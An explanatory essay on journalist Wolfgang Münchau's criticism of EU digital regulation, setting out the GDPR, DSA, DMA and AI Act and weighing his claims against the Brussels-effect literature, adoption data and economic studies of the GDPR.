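# Wolfgang Münchau's criticism of the EU AI Act and European digital regulation

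## Münchau and the European laws he criticises

Wolfgang Münchau is a journalist who writes about the European economy and the European Union. He co-founded and directs Eurointelligence, a news service on European affairs, and writes a column for UnHerd, a British opinion website. Since 2020 he has argued that the EU responds to digital technology by writing rules when it should be building the technology or at least using it. His two main claims are that writing rules does not give Europe power in the world and that the rules hold back artificial intelligence in Europe.

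Four EU laws matter most here. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what online platforms must do about illegal content and other risks, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates the conduct of the largest ones. The AI Act, the newest of the four, sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose.

Münchau came to the subject from business reporting. In the preface to *Kaputt* (2025), the German edition of his book, he recalls a trip with Siemens in the mid-1990s, when he was a young Financial Times correspondent in Germany. He asked an executive about the company's plans for mobile phones. The executive dismissed the question, saying that the big money was in network equipment and that Siemens had just built a state-of-the-art analogue telephone exchange. The exchange turned out to be the last of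 its kind. In the English edition, *Kaput*, Münchau blames close ties between industry and politics for leaving Germany technologically behind. When it appeared in November 2024, he was a columnist for the New Statesman, and he moved to UnHerd soon afterwards.

### The columns

His remarks on digital rules are brief, and most of them sit in columns about something else, such as tariffs or Bitcoin. In order of date:

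- 24 February 2020, Financial Times. Days earlier the European Commission had published a white paper on AI, a policy document that prepares the ground for legislation. Münchau (2020), in *Europe is still in thrall to the analogue mindset*, attacked it for treating regulation as the solution. The date is firm: Matolcsy, then governor of Hungary's central bank, cited it in a letter about the column.
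- 11 September 2024, New Statesman. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had just delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness. Münchau (2024), in *Those delighting in the EU's decline should be careful what they wish for*, accepted Draghi's diagnosis and doubted that the EU could act on it.
- Winter 2024–25, DL News, a site that covers cryptocurrency. Two economists at the European Central Bank had argued that Bitcoin enriches a few at the expense of the many. Münchau, in *Why Europeans are foaming at the mouth about crypto*, replied that their hostility was part of a wider European backlash against technology. The column has no date, but he wrote it after Donald Trump's election victory and before the inauguration of 20 January 2025.
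- 7 February 2025, UnHerd. Europe was waiting for Trump's tariffs, and Münchau used UnHerd (2025) to set out responses other than retaliation, among them a change in how the EU regulates technology.
- 14 July 2025, UnHerd. Trump had announced a 30% tariff on imports from the EU. Münchau, again in UnHerd (2025), advised Brussels not to hit back.
- 2 February 2026, UnHerd. No single event prompted this one. Münchau (2026) had spent a few months building an AI news service as a hobby, a program that scanned hundreds of European websites twice a day, translated the headlines and summarised the stories it selected. He drew on that experience to argue that AI will shape the balance of power between states.

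An older text, a Eurointelligence note of 25 April 2018, survives second-hand in the blog post *A cartel won't be dynamic* (2018), which quotes it and attributes it to Münchau. The note already criticises Europe for falling behind in AI, but gives weak links between universities and companies as the reason. It does not mention digital rules, and the GDPR was still a month from taking effect. If the attribution is right, Münchau noticed the lag before he began to connect it with regulation.

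### Data and platforms

All four laws are regulations in the EU's technical sense, so they bind firms directly in every member state. Each lets authorities set fines as a share of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The table gives the maximum fine under each law. Where it shows both a sum and a percentage, the maximum is whichever is higher.

| Law | Whom it binds | Since when | Highest fine |
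|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Almost any organisation that handles personal data of people in the EU | 25 May 2018 | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| DSA | Online intermediaries, with extra duties for the largest platforms and search engines | 17 February 2024; for the first of the largest platforms, August 2023 | 6% of turnover |
| DMA | "Gatekeepers", the companies behind the dominant platforms | 2 May 2023; the first gatekeepers had to comply by March 2024 | 10% of turnover, 20% for repeat offences |
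| AI Act | Mainly providers and professional users of AI systems, and providers of general-purpose AI models | In force 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages | €35 million or 7% of turnover |

The GDPR applies to nearly every use of information about an identifiable person, outside private life and a few areas such as policing. An organisation needs a legal ground to process such data. Consent is the best known of the six grounds, which also include a contract and a "legitimate interest". People can ask to see the data an organisation holds about them, and in many cases have it corrected or deleted. They also have some protection against fully automated decisions, such as a refusal of credit.

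Two of the law's principles directly affect AI. "Purpose limitation" means that an organisation must collect data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. "Data minimisation" means collecting no more than that purpose requires. Both make it hard for a developer to gather everything now and find out later what is useful. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a post critical of EU digital law, gives the example of AI software that teaches children, where a company could hardly justify recording everything a pupil does with it.

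Münchau describes the GDPR loosely. In the 2026 column he wrongly calls it a directive, which is a law that member states must first write into their own legislation. He also says the EU meant it to stop unsolicited emails and nuisance calls, but the specific rules on those are in a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. The GDPR replaced a general data-protection directive of 1995 and had a much wider purpose from the start. These errors don't refute his complaint that the GDPR damaged data businesses, but they suggest that he is judging the law by what he takes its effects to be and has not looked closely at the text.

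The DSA regulates the procedures of online services, while other EU and national laws define what content is illegal. Hosting services must give users a way to report illegal content and, when they remove or restrict something, must explain why to the person who posted it. Online platforms must also run a complaints system and label advertising. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year the risks their services create for society, take steps to reduce those risks, submit to outside audits, give researchers access to data and keep a public archive of the advertisements they carry.

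The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million after a two-year investigation (Chan, 2025, *Elon Musk's X fined $140 million by EU for breaching digital regulations*). Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) lists three breaches: X's paid-for blue tick misled users, the company obstructed researchers who wanted data, and it had not set up its advertising archive properly. None of these involved a failure to take down posts. Münchau had written in the New Statesman a year earlier that the DSA treats social media platforms as hostile to European culture. That may be a fair reading of the mood in which politicians passed the law, but it does not describe the breaches for which X was fined.

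The DMA is in effect a competition law. Ordinary competition law punishes a dominant company after the authorities have proved an abuse, which can take years, whereas the DMA sets out in advance what gatekeepers must and must not do. For example, they may not rank their own products above rivals' in search results or combine a user's personal data across their services without consent. A gatekeeper that runs a mobile operating system must allow other companies' app stores on it. Bruegel's *How does current DMA enforcement affect digital market competition?* (2025) counts seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft and Booking Holdings, which owns the travel site Booking.com. All seven parent companies are based outside the EU.

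### The AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI in tiers. The top tier bans some practices outright, including "social scoring" (rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them unfairly as a result), building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, unless for medical or safety reasons.

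Most of the act's duties apply to the next tier, high-risk systems (Verfassungsblog, 2024). A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift, and that needs an outside check before sale. It is also high-risk if it serves a purpose on the act's own list, which includes uses in education, hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts.

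Anyone who wants to sell a high-risk system in the EU has to do the following:

- run a risk-management process over the system's whole life, identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and dealing with them (Article 9)
- use suitable training and test data, and check it for errors and bias (Article 10)
- write technical documentation and make sure the system keeps logs of what it does (Articles 11 and 12)
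- give the organisations that use the system enough information to understand its output (Article 13)
- design it so that a person can oversee it and override it (Article 14)
- meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

Before the system goes on the market, the provider must also carry out a "conformity assessment", a formal check that it meets these requirements. For most uses on the act's list the provider does the check itself, but an outside body must check some biometric systems and many regulated products. The organisation that uses the system has lighter duties, chiefly to follow the instructions and put competent people in charge of it.

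The teaching software could fall under two tiers. Silicon Continent points out that such a product is high-risk because it evaluates pupils' learning and steers what they do next. Its makers might well also want it to adapt lessons to a child's frustration, but that feature falls under the ban on inferring emotions in schools.

A system that serves a listed purpose is exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes the initial judgement. Verfassungsblog found this part of the final text disappointing because dangerous systems could avoid the high-risk tier, a concern opposite to Münchau's.

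Below the high-risk tier, the AI Act mostly requires disclosure. A company must tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, unless that is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must say that it is one. Systems outside all these groups, such as spam filters, face almost no requirements.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, have separate rules because nobody can say in advance what customers will use them for. Their developers must document how they built and tested the model, inform the companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these rules. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic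 operations, a threshold that only very large models pass. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

*The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024) quotes Article 99 of the act, which reserves the often-cited 7% fine for the banned practices. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, and the same figures apply to developers of general-purpose models. For small companies, including start-ups, Article 99 sets the limit at the lower of the two amounts.

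The act's duties start at different times. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under the act as adopted, most of the other rules, including those for the high-risk uses it lists, were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. When Münchau named the act in February 2026, its most demanding requirements for companies were not yet binding.

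### Which laws he names

Of the six columns, only the 2026 one mentions the AI Act by name. Münchau names it once, grouping it with the DSA as "anti-tech legislation" the EU passed after Brexit, and does not discuss any of the act's duties. The 2020 column predates the Commission's proposal of the law in April 2021. The New Statesman column appeared six weeks after the act came into force, but Münchau wrote there about data protection and the DSA. In the DL News column, he complains about EU rules on AI in general and names only MiCA, the EU's regulation of crypto-assets, which he considers far from the worst of the EU's technology laws.

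Münchau criticises data protection law more consistently than the AI Act. In the 2020 column that the NZ Herald reprinted, he argued that the EU had put data protection ahead of investment in AI, and he expected Britain to abandon EU data law after Brexit. In 2026 he regretted that Britain still followed the GDPR. Of the six columns, only the July 2025 piece on tariffs does not mention data protection. The columns are therefore good evidence that he thinks Europe over-regulates AI, but very weak evidence that he objects to specific provisions of the AI Act.

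None of the six mentions the DMA, but *Digital Revival* (Stagnaro and Năsulea, 2025), a critical report for a network of free-market think-tanks, devotes two chapters to it. Münchau's view can only be inferred from his general remarks, which point in different directions. His scorn for the idea that regulation brings power would seem to cover the DMA. Yet in February 2025 he wrote in UnHerd that the EU should deregulate its own technology sector and keep its "intrusive regime" for imported services. The DMA, with its seven foreign-owned gatekeepers, fits that description better than any of the other three laws. In July he added that a crackdown on American digital companies would be a weak threat, because the EU has no alternative suppliers. That is a judgement about bargaining with Washington, which he could hold while thinking the DMA a good law.

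## Does writing rules give Europe power?

Münchau first took up this question in his Financial Times column of February 2020, reprinted by the NZ Herald, on the Commission's white paper on AI. He was shocked by how far the Commission played down the American and Chinese lead, though not surprised by the paper's focus on regulation. The Commission had used data from 2016, he wrote, and the gap had grown since. He cited Stanford University's AI Index for the claim that the two countries account for almost all global investment in AI, with Britain and Israel the only others that invest meaningful sums. He also cited Guntram Wolff, then director of the think-tank Bruegel, who put the two countries' share of AI patent filings at 85%.

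Münchau never lays out the steps from these figures to a conclusion about power. If one adds what he wrote in UnHerd in February 2026, the argument is roughly this:

1. The US and China dominate AI, and the EU hardly takes part.
2. A country gains influence over a technology by making it or using it.
3. Writing rules for a technology is neither of these.
4. So the EU cannot gain power by regulating AI.

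Münchau states the first and last steps outright. In 2026 he called it "one of the great European delusions" that the EU could assert its power through regulation, especially of data and AI. Most of the dispute is about the second step, which he only implies.

The first step has held up well. The 85% comes from Bruegel's *Europe may be the world's AI referee, but referees don't win* (2020), where Wolff gives about 45% for the US and 40% for China. If those figures count patents by where companies filed them, as the wording suggests, a European company that filed in America raised the American share. But Wolff also found only four European companies among the top 30 patent applicants, and only two EU firms among the 100 most promising AI start-ups. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) still count the EU among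 the places that host no frontier developer. They define the frontier by the computing power used in training, and France's Mistral falls below their threshold.

Münchau has changed his view of the second step. In 2020 he wrote about investment, patents and military AI, and in Eurointelligence's *The next generation* (2021) he wanted economic policy to focus on competing for high-tech leadership. By 2026 he thought the main benefit came from using AI. He argued that countries that adopt it will become more productive and so grow faster, collect more tax and be able to pay for defence and other technology. He expects the US, China and India to gain influence this way. The newer argument is more favourable to Europe, at least in theory, because a country can use AI that it did not build.

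### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, holds that the EU has a kind of power that Münchau's argument leaves out. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she argued that EU rules spread around the world without treaties or other governments' cooperation. The effect is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules outside the EU because one standard suits them better than several, and *de jure* when foreign governments adopt EU-style rules.

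Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions, all of which must hold:

- **Market size.** The market is so large that few global companies can afford to stay out of it.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The authorities have the expertise and the powers to make rules stick.
- **Strict standards.** There is the political will to set tougher rules than other countries do.
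- **Inelastic targets.** The rules protect or bind something that cannot move away. Capital can leave for another country, whereas consumers mostly stay where they are.
- **Non-divisibility.** Companies find it impractical, or not worth the money, to run one version for the EU and another for everyone else. The reason may be legal, technical or economic.

The GDPR is the standard example of both forms. Google and Apple want European customers, and European authorities can fine them heavily. The law is stricter than most others, and the people it protects live in Europe. On the remaining condition, divisibility, Schwab and colleagues report an argument by Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, that companies had to rebuild their data pipelines, consent tools and storage to satisfy the GDPR, after which they had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. *Brussels effect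 or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) names Apple and Google among the companies that applied GDPR standards worldwide.

Crum's examples of the *de jure* form are California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020. Governments had a practical motive to pass such laws, because the GDPR makes it easier to send personal data to countries whose protection the Commission recognises as adequate. Bradford adds that local companies which already comply with EU rules may lobby for the same rules at home, and that detailed European legal texts are easy for a small administration to copy. Even hostile writers accept that the EU has real power over other countries' rules. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American technology-policy think-tank ITIF, describes the EU as imposing its rules on others through market access.

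The defenders' best argument is that a regulator needs a large market but not a home industry. Europe changed how Google handles data without having a comparable company of its own. Münchau's claim is weakest here because he calls power through regulation a delusion in data as well as in AI.

Münchau could reply that he means a different kind of power. His 2026 column is about which states will grow rich enough to defend themselves, and influence over privacy settings in California does not help them do that. Bradford would grant part of this. She told Global Finance in *How the European Union Rules the World* that the EU has limited hard power, and according to a Cato Institute review of her book, she concedes that its influence over democracy and human rights is waning. She does claim that the EU can set terms for companies in other countries, but her separate explanation of why Europe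 lags in technology does not depend on that claim. Münchau's sentence is defensible as a statement about geopolitical weight, but as a statement about influence over technology it is false for the GDPR and unsettled for AI.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

Market size is the easiest of the five conditions to meet, since the EU has about 450 million consumers. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok thinks the pull of that market is the same for AI as for other products, although he doubts the effect on other grounds.

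The EU's regulatory capacity is growing. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the powers that the Commission's AI Office was to gain over developers of the most powerful models on 2 August 2026: to demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and impose the act's fines. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission sent its first requests for information a month later, to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright.

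The expertise needed to use those powers is more limited. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026), Christoph points to a shortage of qualified evaluators and missing technical standards. In *The EU AI Act*, a briefing published after the August deadline, the law firm Slaughter and May complained that the standards for high-risk systems were "still nowhere to be seen".

Münchau wrote in a 2020 column that the idea of the EU as global regulator "would depend on technology not advancing". The remark is cryptic, but if he meant that rules would fall behind technology, he had a point. The EU had to add its rules for general-purpose models late in the legislative process, after the release of ChatGPT. Slaughter and May notes that a small "student" model can pick up many of a larger model's abilities while staying under the act's computing threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can change the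 threshold or designate a model on other grounds, so this raises more doubt about how fast it can act than about its power.

The AI Act is strict enough, at least on paper. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which exclude the US and China, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The duties for high-risk systems are also demanding, though the EU has postponed them. They apply to fewer products than the debate might suggest. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, an early forecast by Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), cites an estimate that these duties would cover 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

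On inelastic targets, Münchau argued in 2020 that geographic proximity becomes irrelevant when countries trade data. That is true of servers but much less true of the law, because the AI Act covers providers anywhere in the world who put a system on the EU market, and some whose systems only produce output that people use in the EU. A developer cannot avoid the Act by moving its offices to Texas, though it can keep a product out of Europe.

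Whether a company follows EU rules worldwide depends mainly on whether it can sell Europe a separate version. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this would depend on how early in development the two versions have to split. If the rules force a change to a fundamental feature, a company selling both versions must maintain two sets of technology, so it may prefer to sell the European version everywhere. They expected this for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and some legal software. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and government systems, where markets are more regional.

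Crum is more sceptical about applications. Social networks are hard to split by region because their value lies in connecting everyone, whereas users can switch between AI models fairly easily. Carmakers and software firms adapt AI to their own products, and companies already design many phone apps for particular countries. He concludes that AI applications are "far from non-divisible" and expects their market to be more fragmented than that for internet platforms. That prediction seems less convincing for the most capable models, which only a few developers build.

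Opinion is also divided on those models, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers the full documentation and others the minimum. A second set of documents costs little compared with the model. Against this, they cite Iradukunda's argument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Because adapting a model for each market is costly, the code would become a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

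Both can be right because they are talking about different duties. A duty to write a report is easy to confine to Europe, but one that changes how a model behaves is much harder to confine. Slaughter and May points out that running a separate model for each region often takes too much computing power. Christoph's advice to the EU follows from this difference. He says it should make its paperwork so cheap and so useful to other regulators that a developer prepares one package for all of them. Otherwise, he warns, the EU's investment in rules could become "an expensive island".

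### What companies did

The first big test was the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. It is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon among those that signed or said they would. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

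More American companies signed the code than Münchau's description of Europe as "not a player" would suggest. But signing is weak evidence that they changed their behaviour. OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, and Meta must obey the AI Act whether or not it signs.

The marking of AI-generated text is a better example of the *de facto* effect. The AI Act requires providers to make such text detectable by machines. Anthropic responded by embedding a watermark in generated text, apparently by nudging the model's choice of words, though the company says people cannot perceive the difference. Slaughter and May cites Anthropic as a company that has already made a worldwide change to comply with EU rules, apparently referring to the watermark. If so, an EU law has slightly changed what a chatbot writes for users outside the EU. The watermark angered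 many users, which may discourage other companies from doing the same.

Other companies delayed products in the EU. Apple held its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones there until the end of March 2025, about five months after their American release, and blamed the DMA. Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU the same month, a year and a half after the US, following a dispute with the Irish data protection authority over training on users' posts. Neither company held its product back in America as well, so the EU did not set the terms there. Both products eventually reached Europe, as one would expect if the market is too large to abandon. These delays involved the DMA and the GDPR, so they are weak evidence about the effects of the AI Act in particular.

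*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, makes the most optimistic recent case for the effect. It draws on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures, nearly half have their headquarters outside the EU, with more in the US than in any other country. This shows that foreign companies have noticed the act, but any company that sells AI in Europe has to take note of it anyway, and mentioning it in a disclosure doesn't mean following it in other markets, such as Brazil. The article acknowledges that "influence is not the same as impact" and that American firms have met some earlier EU rules by redesigning only their European services.

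### What other governments did

Other governments have adopted the EU's terms more readily than its obligations. Schwab and colleagues trace "general-purpose AI" as a legal concept to the AI Act. They searched twenty jurisdictions for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. South Korea does have a binding act, and its requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors at least resemble the EU's high-risk tier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is too early to tell in detail what difference any of these new laws will make.

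Mok attributes the weaker pull to two developments. Many countries now want their own language models, trained on their own languages and cultures, and the US and China compete through subsidies and export controls. He considers the Brussels effect passive because the EU waits for companies to come to its market. He wants Europe to pursue an active "Brussels Agenda" and take a larger part in setting international standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that Europe could end up with neither technological autonomy nor regulatory influence.

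Crum offers a rival theory, "experimentalist governance", which he takes from the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this theory, several governments face the same problem and none knows what works. Each writes its own rules, watches the others and copies what seems useful. No single government sets the rules for the others, and the EU learns as much from other countries as they learn from it. He thinks the AI Act fits this pattern because it leaves many standards for later and relies on companies to document and justify their own choices. The Act is also hard for other countries to copy whole while it is still changing.

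American state laws are a good test of the two theories. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has nearly identical text, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted at the time. These laws look a lot like the EU's code of practice, which came out two months before SB 53 was signed and also asks for safety frameworks and incident reports.

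The details, however, suggest that the California law has American origins. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. President Biden used the same number in an executive order in October 2023. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison which found that the law's main categories, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. SB 53 also grew out of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which legislators introduced before the EU adopted the AI Act and the governor vetoed in September 2024. The most likely common source is the set of safety frameworks that AI companies began to publish in 2023. New York plainly copied California rather than the EU. This fits Crum's account better than Bradford's, but it doesn't support Münchau's much either, because the states where much of the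 industry works also decided that the industry needed rules.

They did so despite federal resistance. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Congress rejected a proposal in July 2025 to block state AI laws for ten years, but an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge those laws in court.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, drew on this at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026. Her American hosts had just launched the "Carolina Principles", urging governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. She told Axios (*EU tech chief*, 2026) that the US was getting similar safeguards anyway, through state laws and court cases. Stan also cites a settlement from the previous month, in which Meta agreed with 51 attorneys general to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours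 a day.

Virkkunen has a fair answer to anyone who thinks regulation is a European oddity, but not to Münchau's complaint that the EU gains no power from it. If American courts and legislatures reach similar results for their own reasons, the EU may have been right early, but it did not influence them.

The US government has influence that the EU lacks. According to Axios, it can examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before release under a voluntary arrangement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company had submitted its Astra model. The EU was still working on its own framework for such testing. In June 2026 Virkkunen responded to an American cut in access to AI by insisting that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). This is the strongest evidence for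 the older form of Münchau's second step, that influence comes from making the technology. The AI Office can fine a company that sells a model in Europe, but it cannot make the company sell one there or make Washington allow the sale.

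## Do the rules hold back European AI?

Münchau's economic case rests almost entirely on the February 2026 column and its claim that the main benefit of AI comes from using it. He expects AI to cause the biggest productivity shock of our lifetimes. Europe missed the first phase, building the models, and he predicts that it will miss the second, using them, because its attitude hasn't changed. Europeans, he writes, "obsess about data protection", while Americans and Chinese get excited about data start-ups. The growth, tax revenue and power he expects from AI would then go elsewhere.

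Münchau, however, considers Europe's companies a "bigger problem" than over-regulation. In his view, they cling to 20th-century strategies that are bound to fail.

### Using what others make

Before the column, Münchau had already argued in the preface to *Kaputt* that using a technology matters more than making it. He borrows a point from the economist Paul Krugman, who held that a country gains from trade through its imports, because they let it consume what it cannot make profitably itself. Münchau applies this to digital technology, arguing that a country that did not build it can still use it, or buy a minority stake in a company that did.

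His view has some historical support. Meyers (2025), in *European Economic Growth in the Age of AI*, reports that productivity in American services grew by 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2005, compared with 0.9% in Europe, and that better use of 1990s software may explain much of the difference. But making technology matters too. Meyers cites the European Central Bank, which attributes two-thirds of the productivity gap between the EU and the US to high-tech sectors. If AI follows the same pattern, Europe would miss a good part of the gain by using AI without making it.

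A country that relies on imported AI also depends on the supplier continuing to provide it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that hostile users could get round the safeguards. Because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, it was impractical to enforce selectively, and the company switched both models off for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips.

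The European Commission responded that such controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). In Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called Europe a "digital colony" in the making. Soon afterwards, on 30 June, Anthropic announced that Washington had relaxed the controls. The company restored access and promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the government could step in again.

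Münchau wrote four months before this and did not discuss the risk, which weakens the first step of his argument without refuting it. American customers lost access too, and the order applied to one company's models. A gap of under three weeks is a small risk for a business that can change supplier in a few days, but a larger one for a hospital that has built its procedures around one model. Meyers, writing before the order, accepted greater dependence in the short run in exchange for faster adoption. He wanted Europe to strengthen the things other countries need from it, such as the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML, and warned that "buy European" rules would slow adoption.

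### Does Europe use less AI?

Münchau gives no figures for AI adoption. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, quotes a figure from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, showing that 13.48% of European firms were using AI in 2024. Eurostat reported 20% for 2025.

The nearest British and American figures are similar. The UK's Office for National Statistics put the share at 23% in September 2025, and the US Census Bureau put it at about 18% at the end of that year. The three surveys use different questions, and only Eurostat's leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. Those firms tend to use AI less, so the EU's relative position is probably worse than it appears from these figures.

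The European Investment Bank asks EU and American firms the same questions. In its 2025 survey, 37% of EU firms and 36% of American firms said they used generative AI. Among those users, 81% of the American firms used it in at least two parts of the business, compared with 55% of the EU firms. This supports a narrower version of Münchau's claim, that European companies are about as likely to use generative AI but do less with it.

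AI use varies widely within the EU. Eurostat found that 42% of Danish firms used AI in 2025, compared with about 5% of Romanian firms, although the GDPR and the AI Act apply in both countries. EU law therefore can't be the main thing holding Romanian firms back.

Münchau himself compares the EU with Britain, which he thinks could do better than most of Europe because it left the EU before the AI Act. The British figure does look slightly better than the EU average. But the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply anywhere in 2025, and British data law still closely follows the GDPR, so neither law explains a British lead. The comparison can't properly test his claim until the high-risk duties apply in the EU.

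The last steps, from adoption to productivity, tax revenue and power, are harder to check. Münchau estimates that AI can replace 60–80% of reporting jobs, based on his hobby project and his experience in newspapers. Meyers was more cautious in 2025, noting that only a minority of business uses of generative AI had yet produced meaningful value, which is normal while firms learn to organise themselves around a new technology. He also expected the gains to go disproportionately to the owners of capital. European states tax labour heavily, so profits from job cuts may help their budgets less than Münchau assumes, and some of the money will go to American suppliers in fees.

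### The companies

Münchau's example of the "bigger problem" came from the week before the column. Mercedes had relaunched its S-Class with a petrol engine, and on the same day, he wrote, Tesla announced that it was leaving the car business to focus on AI. He was wrong about Tesla, which had said it would stop making two older cars, the Model S and Model X, and use the factory space for robots. It kept the Model 3 and Model Y, which account for nearly all its sales. The contrast between the two companies' priorities is still fair.

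*Kaputt* takes the history back to the early 1970s, when a commission appointed by Chancellor Willy Brandt drew up a timetable for a fibre-optic network. Münchau considers this probably the best technology decision of any modern German government. Helmut Kohl, who became chancellor in 1982, preferred quick results and backed analogue high-definition television together with France. That project ended in 1993. The index of the Neuer Markt, a stock market for young technology companies, later fell from 9,666 points in March 2000 to 318 in October 2002. Many ordinary savers had put money into the market, and the crash left a mood of "never again". In 2013 Angela Merkel called the internet *Neuland*, or uncharted territory, which is also the title of the book's second chapter.

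Münchau says Germany has a "Smith Corona problem", after the American typewriter maker that built computers into its typewriters, quite successfully for a while, but never thought beyond the typewriter. In his account, innovation in Germany was whatever VW, BMW and Mercedes thought it was. He gives bureaucracy a smaller role. He writes that large companies cope with it but small ones don't, and that public funding suits firms with legal departments better than founders.

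Most of these events happened long before the GDPR, so the book supports his ranking of the causes, with companies first and rules second. In *Deutschland's Denouement*, a review for the IMF's magazine, Rosenberg (2025) thinks even this account leaves out too much. He would add Germany's high saving rate and its deep aversion to debt, which held back investment at home.

### What the GDPR did to data businesses

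Münchau claims that the GDPR "destroyed the viability of data businesses in general". He is wrong about the law's original purpose, but several economists have found the kind of damage he describes.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. This is the most dramatic result but one of the less secure, because developers everywhere sell through the same store, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

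In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the US before and after May 2018. They found that the number of EU deals fell by about a quarter relative to the number in the US. The decline was largest among young companies and those that dealt in data. The study covered only early effects.

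*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) measured how exposed companies in 61 countries were to the European market. Exposed companies lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit as the average, while the largest were hardly affected.

Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on competitiveness Münchau welcomed, has said that the GDPR raised the cost of data for European firms by 20% relative to American ones, as Silicon Continent reports. The figure matches an estimate in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues (2024), who used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR, European firms cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to similar American firms. The economists used these cuts to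 estimate how much the effective cost of data had risen. The 20% applies only to data, which is a small part of most companies' total costs.

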